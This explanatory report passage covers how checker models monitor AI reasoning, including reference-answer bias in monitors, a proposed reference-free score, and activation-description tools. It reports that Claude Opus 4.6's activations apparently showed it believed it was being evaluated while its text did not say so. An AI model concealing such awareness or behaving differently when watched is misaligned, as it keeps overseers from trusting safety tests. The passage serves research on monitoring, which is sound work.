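
A checker should judge the reasoning and record a verdict before seeing a reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues revealed the correct answer to monitors that had already given a verdict. Of the faulty solutions they had missed, the monitors then flagged 93.8% of those with wrong answers but only 18.0% of those with right answers. They also withdrew some correct flags. Recording whether the argument is valid separately from whether the answer is right would preserve both judgments.

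How well monitoring works also depends on which model does the checking. Without a reference answer, Claude Fable 5 flagged 73% of all faulty solutions and passed 96% of sound ones, while Qwen3-32B did little better than chance. Even a good checker may struggle to find exactly where an argument fails. When physicists and a pair of AI models independently looked for the first error, they chose the same step only 51% of the time.

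*A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score for cases where no reference answer is available. It combines measures of whether the steps are valid, whether they support the answer, and how consistent the answers and reasoning are across repeated attempts. The score multiplies these components, so good results on some cannot make up for a complete failure on another. Shukla and colleagues have not yet reported any results. Part of the score depends on whether the answer changes when someone alters a step, so it would penalise a model for recovering from the alteration.

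A successful proof shows only that the translated statement is true, so anyone who uses formal proof should compare each formal statement with the original step and test the translator on steps known to be false.

Some errors and influences may leave no sign in the text, and finding them requires looking at the activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions suggested that the model sometimes believed it was being evaluated when its text didn't mention this. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the descriptions indicated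 such a belief more than 5% of the time in 10 of 16 evaluations, while the model's text almost never mentioned it in most of them.

These descriptions can be wrong, because training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward truth. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods. Lindsey writes that Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitors but does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

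The descriptions could also help show whether a model that recovers silently has detected its error. Researchers would check whether the description at the end of a planted wrong step mentions a mistake more often when the model then recovers silently than when it then gives a wrong answer.
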